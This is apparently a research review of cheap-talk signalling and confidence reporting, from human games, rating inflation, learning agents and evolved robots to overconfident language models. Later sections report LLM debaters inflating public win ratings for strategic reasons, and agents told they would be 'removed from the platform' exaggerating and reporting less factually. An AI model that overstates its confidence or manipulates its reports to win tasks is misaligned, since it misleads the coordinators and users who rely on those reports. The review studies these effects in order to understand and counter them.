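Receivers didn't benefit from this extra honesty. At a gap of 4 they earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 or so they would have earned by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. Receivers trusted exaggerated messages too much and could have done better if they had learned to correct for the exaggeration.

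Cai and Wang attribute the pattern to differences in how many steps people reason. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe them. Slightly more sophisticated senders add the gap to the true number, more sophisticated receivers subtract it, and so on. About 75% of participants fitted one of these types. Lafky, Lai and Lim explain that messages stay informative under such reasoning because each further step removes only part of the effect of the truthful starting point.

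Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication in Taiwan. It did not fade with practice in Cai and Wang's experiment, where one session lasted 31 rounds, but it may not last when two senders compete. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an experiment in which two senders with private preferences sent messages to the same receiver. These senders also revealed more than predicted while consistently exaggerating, but the exaggeration grew over time and communication unravelled. The games differ in more than the number of senders, so competition may not be the only reason for the different results.

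### Rating inflation in an online labour market

Laboratory games last an hour or two, but in *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) followed employers' ratings of freelancers on a large online labour market for about ten years. The employers were judging someone else's work, so their ratings are closer to a reviewing agent's reports than to an agent's confidence in its own answer. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of five-star ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in four other online marketplaces.

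Ratings could have risen because freelancers did better work or because employers lowered their standards. To separate the two, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on reviews from the earliest quarter to predict the star rating from the employer's written review, then applied it to later reviews. The predicted average rose from 3.96 to 4.25 stars over ten years, while the actual average reached 4.86. They therefore attributed 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, or about 68%, to lower standards. They also repeated the analysis with a later and larger set of training reviews, and compared the star ratings given with identical sentences in 2008 and 2015.

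| Method | Share of the rise attributed to inflation |
|---|---|
| Model trained on 1,492 early reviews | 68% |
| Model trained on 10,555 later reviews | 57% |
| 7,300 pairs of identical sentences | 52% |

According to the 2020 version of *Reputation Inflation*, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. This increase understates rating inflation if written praise has become inflated too, and overstates it if employers started using harsh words for milder faults.

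Private ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on wording. For a time, the platform also asked employers for a rating that it promised not to show freelancers or other employers. Over nine months, private ratings fell while the public ones for the same contracts rose slightly. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars.

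Filippas and colleagues attribute the difference to employers' reluctance to give bad public ratings. The freelancer may complain or refuse future work, and employers may not want to damage someone's prospects. As high ratings become normal, four stars starts to look bad and does more harm, so employers become reluctant to give even that.

Their formal model doesn't include this last step, because it has only good and bad ratings, and a shift in what counts as "bad" requires a scale with more than two ratings. In the model, when more employers hide bad experiences, a good rating becomes less informative and the wage penalty for a bad one shrinks. Suppose half of freelancers succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 50% of the time. The penalty is then 19% of the value of a successful job if all employers are truthful, and falls towards 13% as truthful employers become rare. The model can therefore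 explain why inflation starts quickly and then slows down.

A change in March 2015 provided a test of the mechanism. The platform began publishing each freelancer's average private rating, updating it only after every five new ratings so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. Private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written reviews barely changed. Across almost 900,000 ratings, the gap between the actual private rating and the one predicted from the review widened by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, then grew by about 0.011 points a month. At that rate, the average private rating would reach the top of the scale in about seven years.

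Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for the rise because the ratings were nearly anonymous. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers were reluctant to harm freelancers once the ratings had consequences. A reviewing agent's scores could rise in the same way when a coordinator starts using them to assign work, if the agent's instructions or training make it reluctant to harm the agents it reviews. Hiding the reviewer's identity would not remove that reluctance.

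Raters may also learn from one another to inflate their ratings. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* finds that newcomers to a platform are less likely to inflate ratings before they become part of its community.

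## Experiments with agents that learn a signalling system from scratch

Unlike human participants, software agents can start an experiment without knowing what "very sure" means. In most of the experiments in this section, messages have no meaning at first, and agents learn by trial and error what happens when they send or believe them. Many of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually chooses more often the actions that led to higher rewards.

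Garrido-Merchán points out that game theorists ask whether informative communication is self-enforcing, while reinforcement learning researchers ask whether a useful code will emerge. The answers can differ, because a code might be stable but never arise, or might stay useful for a long time without becoming stable.

### Negotiators that didn't use a free channel

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had private values for the items, so both could gain if each took what it valued more. They took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they hadn't agreed within a randomly chosen limit of four to ten turns, both got nothing.

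In some versions, the agents could see each other's proposals. In others, they could exchange strings of symbols with no fixed meaning, a form of cheap talk. Self-interested agents received only the value of their own share, while reward-sharing agents received the total value of both shares. The table shows how much of the highest possible joint reward each kind of pair achieved.

| Channel | Self-interested pairs | Reward-sharing pairs |
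|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 95% |
| Free symbols | 75% | 99% |
| Free symbols and visible proposals | 87% | 92% |

Free symbols helped the reward-sharing pairs but not the self-interested ones, which mostly repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. They suspected that playing each game only once contributed to the failure, because agents could not later punish a misleading message.

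Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, repeated the experiment and reached a different explanation. In their version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything without communication, and adding free symbols changed nothing. To test whether the agents were struggling to invent a language, the researchers gave them a much easier task, in which each agent only had to choose which of the three numbers in its proposal to reveal. The second agent tended to reveal its numbers, but the first learned to hide all of its own.

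The first agent did worse when proposals were visible, so hiding them was in its interest. Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed how a negotiation ended, so that an agent had to make the same proposal itself instead of accepting the other agent's. Both agents now did badly without communication and better with free symbols, although their rewards with symbols fluctuated and remained low.

Communication therefore failed because one agent benefited from staying silent, not because of self-interest alone. This explanation rests on a reproduction that didn't fully match the original experiment, in which the free symbols led to a roughly even but unstable split. Noukhovitch and colleagues could not obtain that result even with the original researchers' help.

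Language models, which already share a language, can gain much more from free talk than agents that learn to signal from scratch. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports that free talk raised joint efficiency in negotiations from 18.0% to 63.2% under competitive conditions.

### Varying the conflict of interest

The negotiation game makes it hard to tell how much the agents' interests conflict. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore designed a simpler game in which they could set the amount of conflict exactly. The sender has a target on a circle, and the receiver's target is b degrees further around. Only the sender sees its target. It sends one symbol, and the receiver then picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

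At b = 0, the agents have the same target. At b = 180, their targets are on opposite sides of the circle, so one agent's gain is an equal loss for the other. If the symbol carries no information, the receiver can only guess, and each agent's average loss is 90 degrees. An average loss below 90 for either agent therefore shows that some information got through.

The researchers tried 100 training configurations at each of several values of b and reported the best, so the results show what such agents can learn rather than what they usually learn. The agents' combined loss rose with b, but the symbols were still informative when the targets were 90 degrees apart. At 120 degrees, the symbols conveyed negligible, erratic information, and at 180 degrees they conveyed none.

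The sender's losses with and without communication help explain where communication fades. If the receiver learns to hit its own target exactly, the sender loses b degrees. At b = 60, this is less than the 90 degrees it would lose if the receiver guessed, so the sender gains even from being fully understood. At b = 120, the sender loses more than it would from guessing, so it gains only if the receiver settles for a point between the two targets, which the receiver has no reason to do.

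### Communication and manipulation

When Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the symbols with a number that could take any value, the messages became more informative. But when the two agents' targets were 120 or 150 degrees apart, the receiver used the messages to get close to its own target, and the sender usually lost about that many degrees, well above the 90 it would have lost without communication.

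The researchers call this manipulation. Following work on animal signals, they reserve the word "communication" for exchanges that leave both sides better off than silence would. Measuring only how much information gets through, or how strongly messages affect the receiver, doesn't distinguish manipulation from communication. They suggest choosing the training configurations with the lowest sum of the agents' squared losses, which favours an even split. But at 120 degrees, losses of 0 and 120 give 14,400, which is lower than the 16,200 for two losses of 90, so one also has to compare each agent's loss with its own baseline, as the researchers advise.

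A coordinator might not mind this kind of manipulation, since it would learn an agent's true confidence even when that is against the agent's interest. But it shouldn't count on this lasting, because if the developer keeps training the agent to win tasks, the training will favour any change that makes the agent's confidence harder to read.

### When both sides learn

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two simple learners play Crawford and Sobel's original game, for which the theory makes exact predictions. The state was 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sender had six messages with no preset meaning, and the receiver chose an action between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. Each learner kept a table that estimated the reward for each choice in each situation. It usually made the choice with the highest estimate but sometimes tried others, less often over time. Neither remembered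 earlier rounds, so the sender couldn't build a reputation.

The experiment ran the game 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5. The learners typically settled within a million rounds, and most pairs ended up in an equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, this was either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative. Above 0.3, the only equilibrium is babbling.

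At a bias of 0.12, for example, the most informative equilibrium has three messages: one for 0, one for 0.2 or 0.4, and one for the top three states. The receiver's average squared error is then 0.017, compared with 0.037 for the next best equilibrium and 0.117 for babbling.

Learning by trial and error produced roughly the coarse scale that the theory predicts, even though neither program had information about the other's payoffs. When the programs' interests nearly coincided, however, they did worse than the theory allows. With only six states, complete honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1, because reporting the next state up would move the receiver's response past what the sender wants, but the programs became completely honest only when the bias was almost zero. Their codes came closer to the best equilibrium when they experimented for longer.

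Most of these results also held with other numbers of states and messages and with other payoffs. In one exception, low states were more likely than high ones, and the receiver did worse than if it had ignored every message, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this. The result is a reason for caution about confidence reports on hard tasks, where most agents are unlikely to succeed.

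### Why a biased sender's code never settles

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analysed the same game with a learning sender and a much more capable receiver. As in the original theory, the receiver always knows the sender's current strategy. The sender updates a table of estimated payoffs and favours messages with high estimates, but never completely stops sending messages at random.

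When the sender and receiver want the same thing, babbling can't last. Suppose the sender uses every message equally often in every state, and then by chance uses one message slightly more in state 0.8. The receiver now chooses an action slightly above 0.5 when it sees that message. That action is better for both in state 0.8 and worse in low states, so the sender starts using the message more in state 0.8 and less in low states. The difference grows until the message carries information about the state. With 21 states, the sender's final code always achieved at least 98% of the benefit of full information.

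In their main simulations, however, the code never became fully honest, even when it started that way, because some messages were random. Suppose one message in ten is random and the rest are truthful. When the receiver sees the message for 0.90, it acts on 0.86 to allow for the chance that the message was random. When it sees the message for 0.95, it acts on 0.905. If the true state is 0.90 and the sender only wants the receiver to get it right, the sender therefore does better by sending the message for 0.95. In low states, it exaggerates downward for the same reason. The states at each end of the scale come to share messages, and the sender can remain stuck with this code after random messages have become rare. An agent might thus learn to overstate its confidence because the receiver discounts strong reports, even if the two have no conflict of interest.

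Calvano and colleagues proved that the code never settles if the sender's bias is greater than half the distance between neighbouring states. If it did settle, it would have to do so near an equilibrium, and no equilibrium is stable under this kind of learning.

The earlier four-word scale for a bias of 0.04 shows why. Suppose the sender also has a fifth word that it uses only when experimenting at random. It is equally likely to experiment in every state, so the word carries no information and the receiver acts on 0.5. A sender with a 0.46 chance of success wants the receiver to act on 0.50. The nearest values it can get with its existing words are 0.345 ("possible") and 0.755 ("good"), so it learns to use the fifth word, and the four-word scale breaks down.

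Making the fifth word a synonym for "good" doesn't help. If stronger agents use one of the two words slightly more often, the receiver treats that word as a sign of slightly greater strength. The strongest agents then prefer that word and the weaker ones prefer the other, so the two words stop being synonyms. When agents learn from scratch, their random experiments determine what an unused word means, whereas the original theory let the receiver respond to an unexpected word in whatever way kept the equilibrium intact.

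### Inflation that goes round in a cycle

In the simulations, which used 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, high states shared one or more stable messages. Almost every lower state had its own message, but the message used for each state kept changing. In a low state, the sender would switch to the message of a higher state so that the receiver would overestimate the low one. The receiver's estimate for that message then fell, so in the higher state the sender moved up to another message. Eventually no state used the lowest state's old message, the receiver read it as about 0.5, and the sender began using it for states near the middle. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an escalator.

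A simplified example with eleven possible chances of success and a bias of 0.1 shows one turn of the cycle. Agents whose chance of success is 0.6 or higher always send G.

| Agent's chance | Message before | Message after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B |
| 0.1 | B | C |
| 0.2 | C | D |
| 0.3 | D | E |
| 0.4 | E | F |
| 0.5 | F | A |
| 0.6 to 1 | G | G |

An agent at 0.2 does best when the receiver acts on 0.3, so it switches from C to D, and the other agents below 0.5 also move up one letter. The agent at 0.5 would now share F with the agent at 0.4. Nobody is using A, so the receiver reads it as 0.5, and the agent at 0.5 switches to it. The code is as precise as before, but B to F each now stand for a chance 0.1 lower. The same incentives then cause another round of switching.

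A receiver that keeps up with these changes has an average squared error of about 0.009, all of it from the agents that share G. The best equilibrium in this example has only three messages and an error of about 0.020. It has to be coarse because in equilibrium the sender can have no incentive to switch. Under the cycling code, the sender still has that incentive and keeps switching, but gains little each time before the receiver works out the new meaning. In the simulations, both the sender and the receiver did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

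Reports can therefore remain informative even if inflation never stops. The instability is proved, but the finding that the cycling code is more informative comes only from simulations.

### How much depends on a fast receiver

The advantage depends on the receiver adapting quickly. If a second coordinator still uses the old meanings after the turn shown in the table, it overestimates agents at 0 to 0.4 by 0.1 each and mistakes the agent at 0.5 for a hopeless one. Its average squared error is about 0.036, nearly twice that of the best equilibrium.

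Calvano and colleagues show that their theoretical results still hold if the receiver has to learn, provided it learns much faster than the sender. They haven't tested a receiver that learns more slowly. They expect messages would then be less informative, because the sender would keep adjusting to a response that had already changed. They think communication could collapse into babbling.

A coordinator may well learn more slowly than the agents it coordinates. To tell whether an agent that reports 0.8 is now right only 70% of the time, it needs about 64 recent results at that report for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the agent's developer retrains it every week, its reporting could change before the coordinator has that many results. The coordinator can reduce the problem by keeping the agent's version fixed while it gathers them.

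The receiver's speed may also help explain why the two sets of simulations disagree. Condorelli and Furlan let both sides learn at the same rate and let random experiments die out, and their learners settled. In Calvano and colleagues' version, the receiver responded at once and the experiments never stopped completely. With both differences present, it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

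The effect of reducing experimentation slowly also depends on whether the sender's and receiver's interests conflict. Calvano and colleagues' sender nearly always became completely honest when interests were shared and experimentation was reduced very slowly, but a biased sender ended up worse off if the reduction was too slow. A developer who doesn't know whether an agent's interests conflict with the receiver's therefore can't choose a rate of reduction that is best in both cases.

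Calvano and colleagues also ran simulations with messages that already had a natural meaning, as "90%" does. In these simulations, either departing from that meaning carried a small penalty or some receivers took messages literally. The general patterns were the same, and the sender tended to adopt the natural meanings.

### Robots that compete for food

Evolution can also produce signals without any agent learning during its lifetime. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated groups of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained a point for each moment near food and lost one for each moment near poison. They could also switch on a blue light without losing points. Only eight robots fitted around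 the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

The researchers started with random control programs and bred them for 500 generations. They varied whether the robots in a group were identical or unrelated, and whether they bred from the best individuals or the best groups. They repeated each combination 20 times and compared it with robots whose blue lights they had disabled.

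| Robots in a group | Bred from | Effect of having lights |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | best groups | found food more efficiently |
| Identical | best individuals | found food more efficiently |
| Unrelated | best groups | found food more efficiently |
| Unrelated | best individuals | did worse than robots without lights |

When the researchers bred identical robots from the best groups, two opposite conventions appeared. In 12 of the 20 repetitions, robots lit up near the food, and in the other eight, near the poison. Groups that marked the food scored 260 on average, and those that marked the poison scored 197. The lower-scoring convention still persisted. No population switched conventions in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signalling or only the response would have destroyed the code.

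Unrelated robots bred as individuals tended to light up away from the food, yet in 17 of 20 repetitions other robots still moved towards blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this response arose in early generations, when robots flashed at random. Robots gathered at the food, so most of the light was there, and moving towards it helped others find food. Robots then evolved misleading signals that exploited the response. The attraction to light was weakening by the end of the experiment, so receivers were beginning to adapt.

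For teams of AI agents, this favours rewarding an agent for the team's result rather than for being picked. But group rewards can lose good individuals in weak groups and keep poor ones in strong groups. Unrelated robots bred from the best groups learned to signal usefully, but without lights they were the worst foragers of the four kinds. The review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* likewise describes swarms as doing better, in general, the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's.

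### Why the robots never went completely dark

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied unrelated robots bred as individuals more closely. They measured how well the direction of the blue light indicated the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robots flashed at random at first, but as they became better at finding food, their lights revealed its location. The measure peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. Robots that attracted fewer rivals to the food then did better, and the robots came to flash less often near it.

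The information that the lights gave about food fell sharply but did not reach zero in 500 generations. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the lights become less informative, other robots respond to them less, so a robot that lights up near food loses less by doing so. Mutations then keep some robots that signal near food in the population. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

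The researchers tested the role of mutation by making it a hundred times rarer from generation 250. Flashing near the food became a third less common, but the information remaining in the signal didn't fall measurably. The robots had become better at finding food and more of them gathered there, so even a lower rate of flashing revealed the food's location.

Applied to confidence reports, the result suggests that agents face less pressure to distort them when a coordinator gives them little weight. Frankel and Kartik's model supports a low weight for a similar reason. But the coordinator can make only limited use of the information that remains in the reports, because relying on them more would restore the pressure to distort them.

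### Populations of language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models in groups of 24 could settle on a common code without a coordinator. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group.

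With three of the four models tested, all the agents in a group settled on the same letter within about 15 rounds, and the fourth model took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. When agents using one model chose between Q and M, they split almost evenly in the first encounter, but by the third they chose M 56% of the time. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this preference.

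The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. A few agents that always report "95%" might likewise change what the whole group means by it, if the others adapt to the reports they receive.

Ashery and colleagues show that language models can quickly settle on a shared convention when they all benefit from matching. Both members of a pair in this experiment always received the same reward, whereas agents that compete for tasks lack that common interest. The agents also had nothing to be honest or dishonest about, because the letters stood for nothing and no agent had private information.

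### Confidence itself as the message

None of these experiments had competing agents learn to report their confidence. Their messages were about how to divide items, a point on a circle, a number or the location of food. The number in Crawford and Sobel's game could represent a chance of success, but the sender knows it exactly, whereas a real agent has to estimate its chance and may be wrong. The sender–receiver experiments also didn't have two senders compete for the same task.

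Researchers have trained cooperating agents to exchange confidence reports. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), agents handle successive parts of a task, and each learns to give calibrated reports. The next agent learns to use these reports by training on the ones its predecessor actually produces. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* likewise uses reinforcement learning to teach debating agents to state calibrated confidence and respond to it. Neither method rewards an agent for being chosen over another.

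No known experiment extends this work to competing agents. Such an experiment would give two or more agents imperfect evidence about their own chances of succeeding at a task, have a coordinator assign the task to one of them based on their reports, and then reveal whether that agent succeeded. Researchers could vary the reward for being selected and how quickly the coordinator updates its records to see whether the reports settle into a few coarse levels, keep shifting or lose their meaning.

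## Language models' overconfidence, alone and facing a rival

Language models start with a shared code learned from human text, unlike agents that learn to signal from scratch. They also tend to be overconfident even when they have no rival and nothing depends on the report, so any effect of competition has to be measured against this baseline.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

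In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, solving 59% of them, but mostly underconfident on easier questions about science trivia and reading comprehension.

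These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also designed LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and current age. It guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual chance.

The models reported an average confidence of 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the actual chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the actual chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose by only 46 points while the actual chance rose by 82. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

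A coordinator therefore can't correct every report by the same amount. If it subtracted nine points, the average excess across the six sets, the one-year reports would still be about 16 points too high and the 20-year ones about 20 points too low.

Models also differ greatly in how much they overstate. The table shows five of the eleven on LifeEval.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Average chance of being right |
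|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% |

A router that picked the model reporting the highest confidence would tend to choose Claude Haiku 3, the least accurate of the five, even though nobody gave these models a reason to compete.

For the five models marketed as reasoning models, including the last two in the table, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models also rounded less, giving a multiple of 5% in 61% of their reports, compared with 91% for the others. In the theory of cheap talk, a coarse scale results from a conflict of interest. The models here used one without any conflict, apparently because people round too, so coarse reports alone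 are not evidence of strategy. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What post-training adds

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and hold a conversation, partly by being rewarded for replies that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six models' answers to multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. It measures confidence as the probability that a model assigned to each answer letter. It then sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, a measure called expected calibration error. The figures are averages over the six models.

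| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| After post-training, same prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| After post-training, in chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Post-training made the models somewhat more accurate but much worse calibrated. Coordinators usually receive a stated number, though, and those were poor even before post-training. When the researchers presented each of the four options in turn and asked for a percentage, the average error was 39 points before post-training and 61 points after it in chat format. Three of the four options are always wrong, so these errors mostly reflect high confidence in wrong answers.

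Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer to models either as their own earlier reply or as something the user had written. The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own, an effect the researchers call ownership bias. When models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high" instead of giving a percentage, the difference was equivalent to 27 points.

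This bias matters when one agent reviews another's work. The agent that did the work might report 85% confidence and the reviewer 67% on the same evidence, even if both are copies of one model. The researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right, which reduced overconfidence without retraining.

The answer was the same in both versions and the prompt offered no reward, so ownership bias isn't a response to a promised reward. The habit may still have begun with a kind of competition. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their choices learn the same preference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Jixuan Leng and others, who found that reward models often score high-confidence replies higher whether or not they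 are correct. Candidate replies therefore compete for approval during post-training, and the more confident one has an advantage. This may already have inflated the neutral baseline in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers also compete with one another, largely through published scores on standard tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these tests discourage models from admitting doubt. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth could give partial credit, but its grading scale might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented details.

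Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A model that says it doesn't know the other 40 scores 60, while one that guesses scores 68 on average. A developer that wants to rank first therefore has a reason to prefer the model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose giving each question a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an agent's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if q is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the guesser's average score falls to 68 − 32 = 36, while the other model still scores 60.

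The argument explains guessing more fully than it explains overstated percentages. An accuracy benchmark does not score any percentage attached to the answer, so a model could guess, add "20% sure" and lose no points. Pressure on the percentage has to come from raters or graders who respond to how confident an answer sounds. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists but do not measure how much of models' overconfidence it causes.

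### Training that rewards calibrated reports

Developers can make the report itself part of the training reward. One such rule gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is q and it reports r, its expected reward is

q − [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (r − q)².

The best report is r = q, which earns a reward of q², so the model also gains by becoming more accurate. Without the point for correctness, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0%.

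Mehul Damani and others proposed this kind of reward in 2025. They report that training on correctness alone made calibration worse, while training with this reward substantially improved it without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions the training had not covered. Stephanie Lin and others had found in 2022 that a model could learn to state probabilities that matched its accuracy well.

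Such training can correct both mistaken beliefs and a general tendency to overstate confidence. But it rewards the model only for being right and well calibrated, so it doesn't show what the model will report when claiming higher confidence wins it a task.

### Debaters who both expect to win

A debate makes overconfidence easy to detect because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether G20 countries should share a single carbon market. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and wrote private notes explaining the rating. At that point, it had not seen its opponent's latest speech.

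The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told so.

| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
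| A copy, with the odds stated as 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy, with public ratings | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

In a particular debate, both sides could have had good grounds for rating their chances of winning above 75%, because each had seen a speech that the other hadn't. Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling this logically impossible. But calibrated ratings would still average 50% over all debates, and in three conditions the average was well above that from the start. Human debaters are overconfident too. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, US college debaters put their chances at 65% on average.

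In the condition with stated odds, opening confidence averaged exactly 50.0% but ranged from 36% to 57% across models. About half of the later rise in the average came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which both began below 50% and ended at 54% and 62%, respectively. Two other models, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, began and ended at about 50%. Stating the odds therefore removed most of the overconfidence, and for some models all of it.

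### Belief, strategy or playing the part

The debaters may have sincerely overrated their speeches, or they may have given high ratings to gain some advantage. They had been asked to argue one side, so they may also have been role-playing a committed debater, who would give a high rating.

Prasad and Nguyen had another model compare each confidence rating with the private notes that went with it. When the notes contained a number, the rating differed from it in 9.4% of cases in debates between different models. The figure was 17.6% when copies of the same model debated with private ratings, and 20.4% when they debated with public ones. In the debates between copies, most of the mismatched ratings were higher than the number in the notes. The researchers interpret the 20.4% figure as a sign that models strategically adjust the ratings they make public.

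However, fewer than half of the notes in the public condition contained a number. Across all notes, ratings matched the notes in 86.1% of private cases and 86.2% of public ones, so making the ratings public had no visible effect on how often they matched. The match rate was highest, at 94.4%, when different models faced each other, which was also when confidence was highest. Most of the overconfidence was therefore already in the notes, which suggests that the models were not deliberately misreporting their confidence. They could still have been role-playing, since a model can also role-play in its notes.

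A few notes do describe strategy. One model thought the debate was very close but decided to go above 50 "in order to show how confident I am". Another expected its copy to bet high and concluded that it should "bet the maximum amount".

The second remark points to a flaw in the design. The researchers called the ratings bets, asked models to think of them as dollar amounts, and told the model that checked the notes that the winner receives both bets and the loser forfeits its own. If the winner's own bet is simply returned, the best bet is zero. If it counts as profit, the best bet is 100 whenever the chance of winning is above half. Betting its true probability is not an agent's best strategy in either case. The printed prompt for the public condition also states the 50% odds, although the results describe that condition as lacking them, so it is hard to compare with the private one.

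It is also unclear how much the opponent contributed to the rise in confidence over the rounds. By the closing speech, a model has read much more of its own writing, and ownership bias alone might make it more confident. One could test this by having a model write three speeches for the same motion without an opponent and rate its case after each.

One could measure the effect of taking a side by showing the transcript to a fresh copy of the model that has no side and asking it for each debater's chance of winning. If a debater rates its own chances higher than the copy does, one could then score the debater's forecasts for accuracy. The high rating was probably a sincere belief if it stays high under this scoring, and probably not if it falls. Experiments with explicit payoffs use this approach.

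Prasad and Nguyen tested two changes to the prompt. When asked to consider why their opponent might win, models became only 3.1 points more confident over the debate, rising from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with a rise of 11.1 points without the request. This is consistent with models mistakenly believing their chances are better than they are because they consider only one side, though they might also have taken the request as a hint to sound more modest. When told that their opponent was highly skilled, models still began at 63.9% confidence, almost the same as against an ordinary copy.

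### Competing to survive

In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), agents discussed a task under a prompt describing a zero-sum game with one winner. The prompt told them that the loser would "receive no benefits" and "be removed from the platform", and that completing the task was the first priority. The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.

Another model scored their messages for puffery, meaning exaggerated, uncheckable claims about their own proposals. In some runs, a neutral judge also scored every proposal and gave advice after each round. Factuality in the table is the average rating of individual claims, from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

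| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | Survival prompt and neutral judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions: puffery | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Hard factual questions: accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Research proposals: puffery | 0.74 | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays: puffery | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

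Puffery more than tripled on every task, though it stayed low on factual questions, where boasting can't correct a wrong answer. The judge reduced puffery on all three tasks and partly restored factuality on the two open-ended ones. But accuracy on factual questions fell by half when the judge was added. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative answers that a difficult search requires.

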